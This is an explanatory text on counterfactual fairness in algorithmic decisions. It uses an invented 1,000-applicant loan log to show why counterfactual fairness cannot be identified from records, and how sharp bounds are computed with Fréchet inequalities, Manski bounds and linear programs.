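The loan log has only 1,000 rows, but a longer one would not reveal how group membership shaped the flags. Several different histories could have produced exactly these records, and the number of decisions that depended on group membership varies among them.

### Three worlds with the same records

Each applicant has two potential flags. $W_0$ is the flag they would have as a member of group 0, and $W_1$ is the flag they would have as a member of group 1. The log shows $W_0$ for people in group 0 and $W_1$ for people in group 1, but never both for the same person. Since the model approves everyone without a flag, a decision depends on group membership exactly when $W_0$ and $W_1$ differ.

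The table shows how many applicants have each pair of potential flags in three invented worlds. The two groups have the same counts as each other in Worlds 2 and 3, so each of those worlds has only one column.

| Flag in group 0 ($W_0$) | Flag in group 1 ($W_1$) | World 1, group 0 | World 1, group 1 | World 2, each group | World 3, each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 400 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
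| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

In world 1, a common cause that the log omits explains the whole gap. Some 300 applicants grew up in towns where the main employer closed. All of them fell into debt, and nobody else did. Growing up in one of these towns also made applicants more likely to belong to group 1, so 200 of the 300 are in it. Group membership does not affect the flag.

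In the other two worlds, nothing influences both group membership and the flag. Each applicant has a background factor U, a number between 0 and 1 that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, whichever group the applicant belongs to. In world 2, the flag follows the equation

$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } U < 0.2 + 0.2A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

People with U below 0.2 get a flag in either group, and people with U between 0.2 and 0.4 get one only in group 1. Membership of group 1 therefore adds flags and never removes them. World 3 has the same equation for group 0, but in group 1 the flags go to people at the other end of the range:

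$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A=0 \text{ and } U < 0.2, \text{ or if } A=1 \text{ and } U \ge 0.6 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In World 3, everyone who would fall into debt in group 0 would avoid it in group 1. That is strange, but nothing in the log rules it out.

The lender would see the same records in every world, with 100 flags in group 0 (the people with a "yes" in the first column) and 200 in group 1 (the people with a "yes" in the second column). The two middle rows contain the decisions that depend on group membership. Out of 1,000 decisions in each world, there are none of these in world 1, 200 (20%) in world 2 and 600 (60%) in world 3.

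Counterfactual fairness compares the two potential decisions among people who share a record, and the worlds differ even more on this comparison. This table shows the share of applicants with each record whose decision would change.

| Record in the log | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, no flag (400 people) | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Group 0, flag (100 people) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
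| Group 1, no flag (300 people) | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Group 1, flag (200 people) | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The log is consistent with all 200 declined applicants in group 1 being declined anyway, and also with none of them being declined. The lender could assume world 1 and a declined applicant could assume world 3, and neither would contradict the log. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) treats such disagreement as a general feature of fairness criteria, since people who hold different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same criterion.

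### Why a longer log does not help

A longer log reduces sampling error. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 14.5 to 25.5 points. With a million applicants, it would run from about 19.8 to 20.2. But all three worlds imply a gap of exactly 20 points, so a more precise estimate would not help the auditor distinguish between them. A better statistical method would not help either, because each world would produce the same records and therefore the same answer.

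If people could be randomly assigned to groups before birth, which is impossible, the experiment would distinguish world 1 from the other two. In world 1, 70% of each group would get a loan, because random assignment would break the link between group and home town. In both world 2 and world 3, the two groups' approval rates would be 80% and 60%, as they are in the log. The experiment could never distinguish world 2 from world 3, because each participant would still live in only one group.

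Shpitser and Pearl (2012) draw the same distinction in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. When the attribute has two values, an experiment combined with the log is enough to learn how one group would have fared, on average, as the other. Suppose the experiment finds that 20% of all applicants have a flag when assigned to group 0. Half the applicants really are in group 0, and the log shows that 20% of them have flags. For the overall average to be 20%, 20% of group 1 must also have had flags if they had been in group 0. Even with this experiment, we cannot identify the joint distribution of a person's two potential outcomes without a further assumption such as monotonicity. Here, monotonicity means that membership of group 1 never removes a flag, which is false in World 3.

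Makhlouf and colleagues describe two small graphs that match these two obstacles. The bow graph has an arrow from A to an outcome, here the flag, and a dashed double-headed arrow between the same two variables for an unobserved confounder. It is the simplest graph in which records do not identify even the total effect. Worlds 1 and 2 both fit it, because the association between group and flag could come entirely from the confounder or entirely from A's effect on the flag.

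The w-graph shows the obstacle that remains even when there is no confounder. It represents $W_0$ and $W_1$ together by placing two copies of the world side by side, one where A = 0 points to $W_0$ and one where A = 1 points to $W_1$. The background factor U points to both flags because they belong to the same person. With the flags at the bottom and everything else at the top, the arrows form the letter W, which is unrelated to our name for the mediator. An experiment can show the distribution of each flag separately, but not their joint distribution. Makhlouf and colleagues call this joint probability the simplest counterfactual quantity that is not identifiable.

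*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) describes the missing information as a coupling, a rule that pairs the values people have in one world with the values they would have in another. The log contains both lists of values, but the pairing comes from the causal model. Worlds 2 and 3 have identical lists but different pairings.

### The general result

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the loan example is typical. They assume that the auditor knows the complete causal graph and that there are no unobserved confounders. The auditor can then use the records to identify the total effect and its direct and indirect parts for the whole population, for one protected group, and for people who share the same values of the observed confounders. The auditor cannot identify these effects for people who share a value of the mediator or the decision, or for a single person, except in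 degenerate cases where the graph has no route for the influence and the effect must be zero.

Counterfactual fairness conditions on the whole record, including the mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the measures behind counterfactual fairness cannot be identified from observational data if there is at least one mediator, even when the full causal graph is known. Their reason is that these measures need the joint distribution of two potential outcomes, and nobody ever observes both for the same individual. That joint distribution is also what separates worlds 2 and 3.

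They illustrate this with a company that sets salaries. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, let W be performance and let S be salary. In their first model,

$$W \leftarrow -A + U_W, \qquad S \leftarrow A + W + U_S,$$

where $U_W$ and $U_S$ follow bell curves centred on zero. Being male lowers performance by one unit and raises salary directly by one unit, so everyone would earn the same as a member of the other sex. In the second model, $U_W$ counts with its sign reversed for men. A bell curve centred on zero looks the same when flipped, so the records don't change. But a person with $U_W = 1$ would now earn two units less as a man than as a woman. World 3 uses the same trick, since it is world 2 with the range of U turned around for group 1.

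*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, acknowledges that different structural equations can agree on the result of every experiment and still imply different joint distributions of the counterfactuals. The paper uses structural equations anyway, arguing that non-trivial statements about fairness to individuals require them.

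The same gap appears in older work on blame. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. Lawsuits depend on such questions, as do studies of whether an exposure caused someone's disease. For flagged applicants in group 1, the probability of necessity is the chance that they would not have been flagged in group 0, which is 0%, 50% or 100% in our three worlds. The paper finds that frequency data alone cannot identify this probability, even without confounding.

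*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) argues that the probability becomes identifiable under independence assumptions that it calls "arguably natural and realistic". For example, if the loan log has no confounder and a person's two potential flags are independent of each other, the share of decisions that depend on group membership is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. But independence is hard to believe for debts, because someone with poor health or a reckless streak would be more likely than average to fall into debt in either group. We cannot test this assumption with records, so confidence in the 44% has to rest on the argument for independence.

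### Would equal approval rates settle it?

If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, an auditor could check it by computing the group gap from the log. Rosenblatt and Witter defend this equivalence with two theorems, one for each direction.

To prove that parity leads to counterfactual fairness, they start with any predictor whose outputs have the same distribution in both groups. They use its output as the person's latent variable and define a new predictor that returns this variable, so both predictors make the same predictions. In the causal model just built, changing A doesn't change the latent variable. The new predictor's predictions therefore don't change either, which makes it counterfactually fair.

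A second invented lender shows the problem with using this as evidence. It has 500 applicants in each group, flags 100 in each, and approves everyone else, so its group gap is zero. Even without confounding, the same people might have flags whichever group they were in, in which case no decision depends on membership. Or the 20% who would have flags in group 0 and the 20% who would have them in group 1 might be entirely different people, in which case 40% of decisions depend on membership. The proof assumes the first possibility by treating approval as a fixed trait of the applicant, but whether approval is fixed is what the auditor wanted to find out. Rosenblatt and Witter do say that they build "a causal model of our choice", and they accept that parity is not enough once someone else has specified the model.

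Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who introduced counterfactual fairness, makes this objection in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The mistake, in Silva's view, is to treat a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Silva's own counterexample uses a score X with a bell-curve distribution in each group. The predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above or below their group's average:

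$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

This satisfies parity by construction. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group, which we cannot learn from any data. If ρ is 1, someone who scored two standard deviations above their own group's average would have scored two above the other group's average had they belonged to it. If ρ is 0.5, they would on average have scored only one above it.

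The result also undermines the earlier conclusion that a model using W − A is counterfactually fair when W = A + U. That equation assumes that each person has the same U in both worlds. If each person instead has a separate background factor for each group, and these factors have the same distribution, the records look exactly the same but W − A may differ between the worlds. The model's fairness then depends on a feature of the equation that, as Silva points out, not even an experiment could detect.

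Conversely, counterfactual fairness implies parity if the protected attribute shares no common cause with the other variables in the model. A gap in the log would then refute a claim of fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for the Berkeley case and concludes that, without confounding, any valid test of parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness. In our loan log, a gap of 20 points would then mean that at least 20% of decisions depend on group membership, as they do in worlds 2 and 3. In world 1, the lender would fail the same test even though no decision depends on membership.

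The argument therefore depends on whether confounding is plausible. Rosenblatt and Witter remark that none of the causal models they know of has an arrow pointing into the protected attribute. Silva replies that papers introducing a new idea keep their examples simple. Plečko and Bareinboim checked two standard datasets. In the COMPAS data, race is associated with both age and sex, and in a widely used set of census records, sex is associated with both age and race. Someone's race does not determine their age, so something else must link the two, such as migration patterns or how people came to be included in the data, and neither dataset records what it was. An auditor who claims there is no common cause therefore needs evidence for that claim.

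In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue that counterfactual fairness matches different group measures depending on how the data arose. Suppose the police report and prosecute crimes by one race more often, although race does not affect who commits them. Counterfactual fairness then matches parity. If entry into the data depends on people's group and true outcome, counterfactual fairness matches equalized odds, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions among people with the same outcome. If entry depends on their group and the model's inputs, as when a bank sees only certain kinds of customer, counterfactual fairness matches calibration. Calibration requires that a given prediction comes true equally often in each group.

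They tested this on census data with a simulated protected attribute. Their counterfactually fair predictor had a group gap of 0.05 percentage points in the first setting, and 13 and 14 points in the other two. An auditor who applied the parity test in either of those two settings would have rejected a predictor that was fair by design. The auditor cannot choose the right test from the log alone, because the log does not show which setting produced it.

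The equivalence also requires two assumptions that matter for our lender. One is faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. This excludes the second lender's case, where losses for some people offset gains for others. The other is that the protected attribute does not influence anything that affects the outcome being predicted. The loan example violates this assumption if membership of group 1 pushes some people into debt and earlier debts make repayment harder.

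Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among people with the same value of a latent variable, such as a student's underlying ability. They agree with Silva that overall parity is generally not enough for counterfactual fairness. Their proof assumes that a known formula recovers the latent variable exactly from a person's record. The loan log does not meet this condition in world 2, where a flagged member of group 1 could have any U below 0.4.

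Their definition also tests something slightly different. A student's homework depends partly on chance, such as a noisy neighbour, and Generali Lince and colleagues draw this chance afresh in the counterfactual world. They compare what usually happens to students of a given ability in each group, so they don't need to know how one student's actual and counterfactual results are related. This removes the obstacle in the w-graph. But a model can then pass even if a particular student would have received a different grade in the other group, which a student challenging that grade might find unsatisfying.

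### What would it mean to change the group?

So far, we have treated $W_0$ and $W_1$ as definite facts that the log does not record. Some critics doubt that such facts exist when the attribute is race or sex.

Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom an algorithm rates as high-risk. They leave open whether, in the counterfactual world where Bob is white, his parents and grandparents would also be white, and whether his family would live in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a majority-white one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* asks what could justify changing a person's race while keeping almost everything else about them fixed.

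The choice can change the numbers. In world 1, no decision depended on group membership because each applicant kept the same home town in both groups. If being in the other group also means growing up where that group tends to live, home town becomes a mediator. The same 20-point gap then counts as an effect of membership, and at least 20% of decisions depend on membership, even though we have no new information about the applicants. A reported range for "the effect of race" is therefore incomplete unless the auditor says which change they mean.

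In 2019, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection, that counterfactual tests treat race as a trait that could be switched while the rest of the person stayed the same. She argued that race is a social category, and that the practices and meanings attached to it are part of what it is. In 2020, the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied a similar argument to causal graphs. An arrow from sex to choice of department represents the choice as a separate effect of sex. If some of the social facts drawn as effects of sex are partly what makes sex the category it is, no intervention can change sex first and those facts only as a result.

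If this objection is right, the problem with the loan log is worse than missing data, because $W_0$ would have no true value for a member of group 1. A range for the share of decisions that depend on membership would then describe a quantity that does not exist. The objection would not affect the group gap, which needs no counterfactual.

Silva rejects the version of this argument that says no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause because race has many components and nobody could control all of them at once. This objection is a fair answer to the worry about complexity, but it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who deny that the components are effects in the first place. Courts ask counterfactual questions despite this dispute. Anthis and Veitch cite the "but-for causation" test in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case.

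A more constructive reply is to replace race or sex with something that could be changed. In 2011, James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed studying the attribute as a decision-maker perceives it, starting from the moment of perception and treating everything earlier as background. This makes the counterfactual much clearer, and audits with paired applications measure the effect of this perception. For our lender, as noted earlier, this approach also makes the answer trivial, so there is nothing to bound. An auditor could choose an earlier starting point, such as when an employer or a previous lender first perceived the applicant's group, but the effect of that perception on the flags would again be unknown.

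The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested in 2014 that researchers study specific components associated with race, such as the socioeconomic conditions in which someone grew up. They can then ask how much of a disparity would remain if those conditions were the same across groups. Suppose the loan log also recorded childhood income, which was low for 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Within group 1, suppose 50% of people with low childhood incomes have flags and 25% of the others do, which gives the group's overall flag rate of 40% in the log. If group 1 had group 0's mix of incomes, its flag rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%, so half of the 20-point gap would remain.

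Records can identify this figure if nothing unobserved influences both childhood income and the flags, and it may be more useful to a policymaker than an answer about changing someone's race. But it is a group average, so it can't be used to determine which of the 200 declined applicants in group 1 would have received a loan if they had grown up richer. That again depends on two outcomes that nobody sees together.

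## How are bounds computed, and how wide are they?

An auditor cannot use the loan log to choose between the three worlds, but can use it to rule out others. For example, if nothing influences both group membership and the flag, the log rules out any world in which only 5% of decisions depend on membership. Bounds give the range of values that remain possible, and for a log as simple as the lender's we can work them out by hand.

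### The loan log without confounding

If there is no confounding, each group would have had the other's flag rate if its members had belonged to the other group. So 20% of all applicants would have a flag if they were in group 0 ($W_0=1$), and 40% would have one if they were in group 1 ($W_1=1$). The auditor does not know b, the share of applicants who would have a flag in both cases.

The Fréchet inequalities, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, limit the overlap between two events with known probabilities p and q:

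$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p,\,q).$$

The overlap cannot exceed the probability of the rarer event, and the events must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1. Here the overlap b lies between 0 and 0.2. A decision depends on membership if the applicant would be flagged in exactly one of the two groups. The share of such applicants is (0.2 − b) + (0.4 − b), or 0.6 − 2b, so it lies between 20% and 60%. The bounds are sharp because the log is compatible with both World 2, which has the largest possible overlap, and World 3, which has none.

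The bounds for individual records depend on the same unknown, b. Among declined applicants in group 1, the share who would have been approved in group 0 is (0.4 − b)/0.4, which is between 50% and 100%. So at least 100 of the 200 declined applicants in group 1 would have received a loan in group 0, although the auditor could not identify any of them. Among the 300 approved applicants in group 1, between none and a third would have been declined in group 0.

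Jin Tian and Judea Pearl gave general formulas for such cases in *Probabilities of Causation*. Without confounding, the share of people who would have a flag only as members of group 1 satisfies

$$\max\{0,\;P(W{=}1\mid A{=}1)-P(W{=}1\mid A{=}0)\}\;\le\;P(W_0{=}0,\,W_1{=}1)\;\le\;\min\{P(W{=}1\mid A{=}1),\;P(W{=}0\mid A{=}0)\}.$$

For the loan log, this gives a range of 20% to 40% for the share of applicants who would be flagged only if they were in group 1. Another 0% to 20% of all applicants would be flagged only if they were in group 0.

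### The loan log with unrestricted confounding

World 1 falls outside these bounds because no decision in it depends on group membership. To include it, an auditor has to allow for a hidden common cause of group membership and the flag. One group's flag rate is then no longer evidence about the other group.

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to bound an average effect by filling in whatever the records lack with the most extreme possible values. Half the applicants are in group 1, where the lender approved 60%. The records don't show how many of the other half would have been approved in group 1, so it could be all or none of them. If everyone belonged to group 1, the approval rate would be at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 80%. By the same reasoning, the rate if everyone belonged to group 0 would lie between 40% and 90%. The effect of group 1 membership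 on approval is the first rate minus the second, so it lies between 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. (This is the total effect defined earlier with its sign reversed.) One rate can be at its lowest while the other is at its highest because the missing decisions belong to different people.

Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, recover the general formula:

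$$P(A{=}1,\hat Y{=}1)+P(A{=}0,\hat Y{=}0)-1\;\le\;\text{effect}\;\le\;1-P(A{=}1,\hat Y{=}0)-P(A{=}0,\hat Y{=}1).$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the interval always has a width of 1 and contains zero. The records affect only the interval's position. An auditor who places no limit on confounding therefore cannot show from such a log that membership has an average effect, however large the group gap is.

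The result is worse for individual records, because each applicant could have received any decision in the other group. The share of declined group 1 applicants who would have been approved in group 0 could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same is true of every other record and of the log as a whole.

### Why refuting fairness is easier than certifying it

Suppose again that there is no confounding, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the two approval rates. For a lender that decides by a single flag, the reasoning above gives

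$$|p_0-p_1|\;\le\;\text{share of decisions that would change}\;\le\;\min(p_0+p_1,\;2-p_0-p_1).$$

The table applies this to the loan log and three other invented lenders.

| Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 | Lowest share that would change | Highest share that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 0% | 2% |

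A gap in approval rates raises the lower limit above zero, which refutes counterfactual fairness. Equal rates make the lower limit zero but don't reduce the upper limit. If the lender approves 70% of each group, up to 60% of decisions could still depend on group membership. The upper limit is zero only if the lender approves everybody or nobody.

At most 2% of the last lender's decisions could change, which comes close to a certificate of counterfactual fairness. But the lender declines 1% of applicants, and among those declined in group 1, the share who would have been approved in group 0 could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

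### The general method

Calculating bounds by hand becomes impractical once a model uses several inputs that influence each other. The usual method, from Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl's *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), is to search over all causal models that fit the log.

The set of models to search can be reduced because the background factor $U_W$, which could take infinitely many values, can affect the flag in only four ways. An applicant would have a flag in neither group, only in group 1, only in group 0, or in both. A response-function variable records which of these four applies. It can replace $U_W$ without loss, because two applicants with the same response function would have the same flag in every situation the model can describe. In general, a variable with $k$ possible values whose direct causes can take $m$ combinations of values has $k^m$ response functions. For the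 flag, $k$ and $m$ are both 2, which gives $2^2 = 4$.

The next step is to divide the population into types. Let $q_{a,ij}$ be the share of applicants who are in group a and have $W_0=i$ and $W_1=j$. Two groups and four response functions make eight types. The auditor does not know any of the eight shares, but the log gives the totals of certain pairs:

$$\begin{aligned} q_{0,00}+q_{0,01}&=0.4 &\quad& \text{(group 0, no flag)}\\ q_{0,10}+q_{0,11}&=0.1 && \text{(group 0, flag)}\\ q_{1,00}+q_{1,10}&=0.3 && \text{(group 1, no flag)}\\ q_{1,01}+q_{1,11}&=0.2 && \text{(group 1, flag)} \end{aligned}$$

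No share can be negative. The share of decisions that depend on membership is $q_{0,01}+q_{0,10}+q_{1,01}+q_{1,10}$, since these are the types whose two flags differ. The lender's rule adds no unknowns, because the auditor knows it.

Finding the smallest and largest values of such a sum, subject to such equations, is a linear program, which standard software can solve. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives the same program with eight unknowns for any yes-or-no cause and outcome that share a hidden common cause. For the loan log, the minimum is 0, which occurs in World 1. The maximum is 1, which requires every applicant to be of a type whose flag would change.

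The auditor adds assumptions as extra equations. If there is no confounding, each of the four response functions must be equally common in both groups. The groups are the same size here, so $q_{0,ij}=q_{1,ij}$ for every i and j. Adding these equations leaves one free number, the overlap b, and the program returns the same bounds as before, 20% and 60%. To bound the claim for one record, the auditor counts only the types that could have produced that record and divides by the record's frequency in the log.

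*Partial Identification of Counterfactual Distributions* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) splits the argument that the bounds are sharp into two parts. First, the bounds are sound because every causal model that fits the log corresponds to a set of shares that satisfies the equations, so the true value cannot lie outside the bounds. Second, they are tight because each extreme solution is itself a causal model that would have produced exactly this log. A narrower interval would exclude the value of at least one of these two models, even though that model fits the log. In a linear program, every value between the bounds is also possible, because mixing the two extreme solutions in any proportion still satisfies the equations.

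### Fair, unfair or undetermined

Exact equality is a strict standard, so auditors often allow a tolerance, τ. For people who share a record, let Δ be the approval rate they would have had in the other group minus the rate they actually had. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, use bounds on Δ to reach one of three verdicts:

| Position of the bounds | Verdict |
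|---|---|
| Both ends between −τ and τ | Fair |
| Both ends above τ, or both below −τ | Unfair |
| Anything else | Undetermined |

For the 200 declined applicants in group 1, Δ lies between 0.5 and 1 if there is no confounding, so the lender is unfair to them at any tolerance below 0.5. With unrestricted confounding, Δ lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds neither establish unfairness nor provide evidence of fairness.

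Wu, Zhang and Wu did not use a linear program to calculate their bounds. They assume that the auditor knows the causal graph and that there is no hidden confounding, and they derive a formula. If the record includes every mediator, the formula reduces to

$$\min_{w'}P(\hat Y{=}1\mid a',w',z)\;\le\;P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}{=}1\mid a,w,z)\;\le\;\max_{w'}P(\hat Y{=}1\mid a',w',z).$$

The value the mediator would have had is unknown, so the formula uses the least and most favourable values. It is quick to compute, but its bounds can be loose. For a flagged applicant in group 1, it gives bounds of 0 to 1, because an unflagged applicant gets a loan and a flagged one does not. The sharp bounds are 0.5 to 1. The formula's bounds are wider because they allow for every flagged applicant in group 1 keeping the flag in group 0, where only half as many people are flagged.

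They tested the formula on 100,000 artificial cases from a causal model they had built, so they could calculate the true values. For four records, the true values were 0.328 (bounds 0.105 to 0.399), 0.467 (0.177 to 0.471), −0.038 (−0.082 to 0.147) and 0.145 (0.145 to 0.374). Every interval contained the true value, which was at or very near one end in two cases. At their tolerance of 0.05, the first, second and fourth records would be correctly judged unfair. The third would be undetermined, though its true difference was within the tolerance.

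The same experiment shows the danger of choosing a single causal model instead. Kusner and colleagues had proposed an approach that assumes background factors add to the effects of the other variables. Wu, Zhang and Wu used it to train a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions, that was intended to be fair. Because the true equations were not additive, the trained model was as unfair as possible to people with one of the four records, with a true Δ of 1.000.

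The other dataset was Adult, a standard set of 65,123 census records, in which income stands in for the decision. For an ordinary logistic regression, the paper reports intervals for four records: 0.000 to 0.321, 0.000 to 0.523, 0.304 to 1.000 and 0.398 to 1.000. It describes all four as violations, but under its own rule the first two are undetermined. The other two are enough to show that the model as a whole fails.

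They then adjusted the model's outputs until the bounds for every record fell within the tolerance. The four intervals shrank to lie between −0.047 and 0.050, and accuracy on new cases fell from 77.2% to 69.5%. A log can therefore support the conclusion that a model is fair if the developer designs the model to keep the bounds within the tolerance, with some loss of accuracy, and if the assumed graph is right.

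### What the linear program gains

Later in 2019, Wu and colleagues applied Balke and Pearl's linear program to fairness in *PC-Fairness*. They built a small causal model with four yes-or-no variables and compared their bounds with those from earlier formulas. The table shows the results when the model had no hidden confounder. The last column applies the paper's tolerance of 0.1.

| Quantity | True value | Earlier formula | Linear program | Verdict from the linear program |
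|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect along chosen paths, whole population | 0.1793 | −0.2605 to 0.2656 | 0.1772 to 0.1836 | Unfair |
| Δ for record 1 | 0.3438 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | Undetermined |
| Δ for record 2 | −0.0557 | −0.4383 to −0.0212 | −0.0783 to −0.0212 | Fair |
| Δ for record 3 | 0.2318 | −0.1192 to 0.2979 | 0.1282 to 0.2847 | Unfair |
| Δ for record 4 | 0.0800 | −0.2101 to 0.2070 | 0.0110 to 0.1499 | Undetermined |

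The earlier formulas left all five undetermined, but the linear program settled three. The interval for the population effect narrowed the most, from a width of 0.53 to 0.006. Record 1 shows the method's limits, since its true value is more than three times the tolerance but its lower bound is just under 0.1. These bounds are sharp, so a better algorithm could not narrow them.

The gain on real data was smaller. Wu and colleagues calculated bounds for eight combinations of age, education and marital status in the Adult data. At a tolerance of 0.1, the linear program's bounds show that four combinations are unfair and one is fair, and leave three undetermined. The earlier formula's bounds show that three are unfair and one is fair, and leave four undetermined. The program narrowed several intervals a great deal, but in one example, from 0.1676–0.5289 to 0.4419–0.5289, both intervals lie above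 the tolerance, so the verdict is unfair either way.

All eight intervals assume no hidden confounding. An auditor would have to defend that assumption, given the associations that Plečko and Bareinboim found in census records.

### Why hidden confounding gives a width of 1

Wu and colleagues also tested a version of their causal model that had a hidden confounder. The four records they examined gave these bounds:

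| Record | Bounds | Width | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4548 to 0.5452 | 1 | 0.1507 |
| 2 | −0.5565 to 0.4435 | 1 | −0.0928 |
| 3 | −0.5065 to 0.4935 | 1 | 0.0561 |
| 4 | −0.4598 to 0.5402 | 1 | 0.0548 |

Each interval in the table contains the true value, which the paper presents as a validation of the method, but this result was almost guaranteed. Each quantity is a counterfactual approval rate minus an observed one. The log fixes the observed rate, r, but does not constrain the counterfactual rate, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the difference must lie between −r and 1 − r. The lower ends in the table are the negatives of the observed rates, which are about 45%, 56%, 51% and 46%.

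An interval of this form always contains zero, so it can never show unfairness. It can show fairness only if the tolerance is at least 0.5, which is unreasonably large. At a tolerance of 0.1, three of the four records are actually within the tolerance and one is outside it, but an auditor would have to call all four undetermined.

The width can be less than 1 if the hidden confounder does not influence the decision directly. Bellot gives an example with the same structure as the loan graph. A hidden cause links the protected attribute and the mediator W, while the decision depends only on W and independent chance. A person receives a favourable decision with probability 0.4 if W is 0 and 0.6 if W is 1. The bounds on the average effect are −0.080 to 0.120. If the hidden cause can also influence the decision directly, they widen to −0.480 to 0.520.

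The first interval is narrow because the mediator can move the decision by only 20 percentage points. Manski's formula puts the effect of the attribute on the mediator between −0.4 and 0.6, and multiplying by 0.2 gives bounds of −0.08 and 0.12. If the log holds all of the model's inputs, hidden causes can affect the decision only through those inputs, so the bounds can be no wider than the model's sensitivity to them. An auditor who knows that a model gives little weight to any input the attribute could have influenced may therefore be able to certify it as fair within a tolerance, even with unrestricted confounding upstream. This does not narrow the bounds for the loan model, because its one input can change the decision from approval to refusal.

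### Larger problems

The number of types grows very fast with the number of causes. Suppose the flag depended on group membership and five other yes-or-no variables. These six causes can take 64 combinations of values, so the flag would have $2^{64}$ response functions, about 18 billion billion. Rossetto and Antonucci count the types for the Berkeley admissions data, which have two sexes, six departments and two possible decisions. Department choice can respond to sex in 6² = 36 ways, and the decision can respond to the 12 combinations of sex and department in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Multiplying these by the two sexes gives 2 × 36 × 4,096 = 294,912 types.

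Most of these distinctions don't affect the answer. If two types appear together in every equation and in the quantity of interest, the program can treat them as one. Suppose the auditor of the loan log wants to know only how many declined applicants in group 1 would have been approved in group 0. How members of group 0 would have fared in group 1 is then irrelevant, so $q_{0,00}$ and $q_{0,01}$ can become a single unknown, and so can $q_{0,10}$ and $q_{0,11}$. The two unflagged types in group 1 can also merge, which leaves five unknowns instead of eight.

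*Canonical Domain Reduction for Partial Counterfactual Identification* (Choe, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proves that merging types in this way never changes the sharp bounds. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves a similar result for four families of probabilities of causation. Rossetto and Antonucci use the same idea to reduce the 294,912 Berkeley types to 60.

The smaller program gives the same wide bounds as the large one would. Without assumptions about confounding, the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley lies between −0.691 and 0.688. The standard assumptions give a single estimate of 0.043. Rossetto and Antonucci warn that it could be completely wrong to conclude from this estimate that there was no discrimination, but their interval isn't evidence of discrimination either.

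Bounds are harder to compute when the causal graph contains several independent hidden causes. Suppose one hidden cause links group membership to the flag and another links the flag to a second mediator. The probability of any combination of the two causes is then the product of two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. An auditor could keep the program linear by ignoring the independence, but the bounds might be wider than necessary.

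Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) prove in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* that, for any causal graph whose observed variables have finitely many values, each hidden cause can be replaced with a variable that also has finitely many values. In one example with three yes-or-no variables and two hidden causes, 32 values for each hidden cause are enough. The bounds are then found by solving a polynomial program, an optimization problem in which unknowns can be multiplied together. These bounds are sharp, but finding them may take exponentially long, so they also offer an approximation based on random sampling, which needs a prior distribution over the unknowns.

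For graphs in which each cluster of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes, Bellot's paper gives conditions that hold exactly when a single linear program is enough to compute the bounds. An auditor can check these conditions on the graph itself to avoid unnecessary work. The accompanying software package, partialid, runs the check and reports whether the resulting interval is sharp.

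For other graphs, the choice of software can affect whether the bounds are valid. Many general-purpose solvers start from one causal model that fits the data and search for others with more extreme values. If such a solver stops too early, it returns an interval that is too narrow. In the loan example, it might return 25% to 50% when the sharp bounds are 20% to 60%. An auditor with a tolerance of 50% would wrongly certify the lender.

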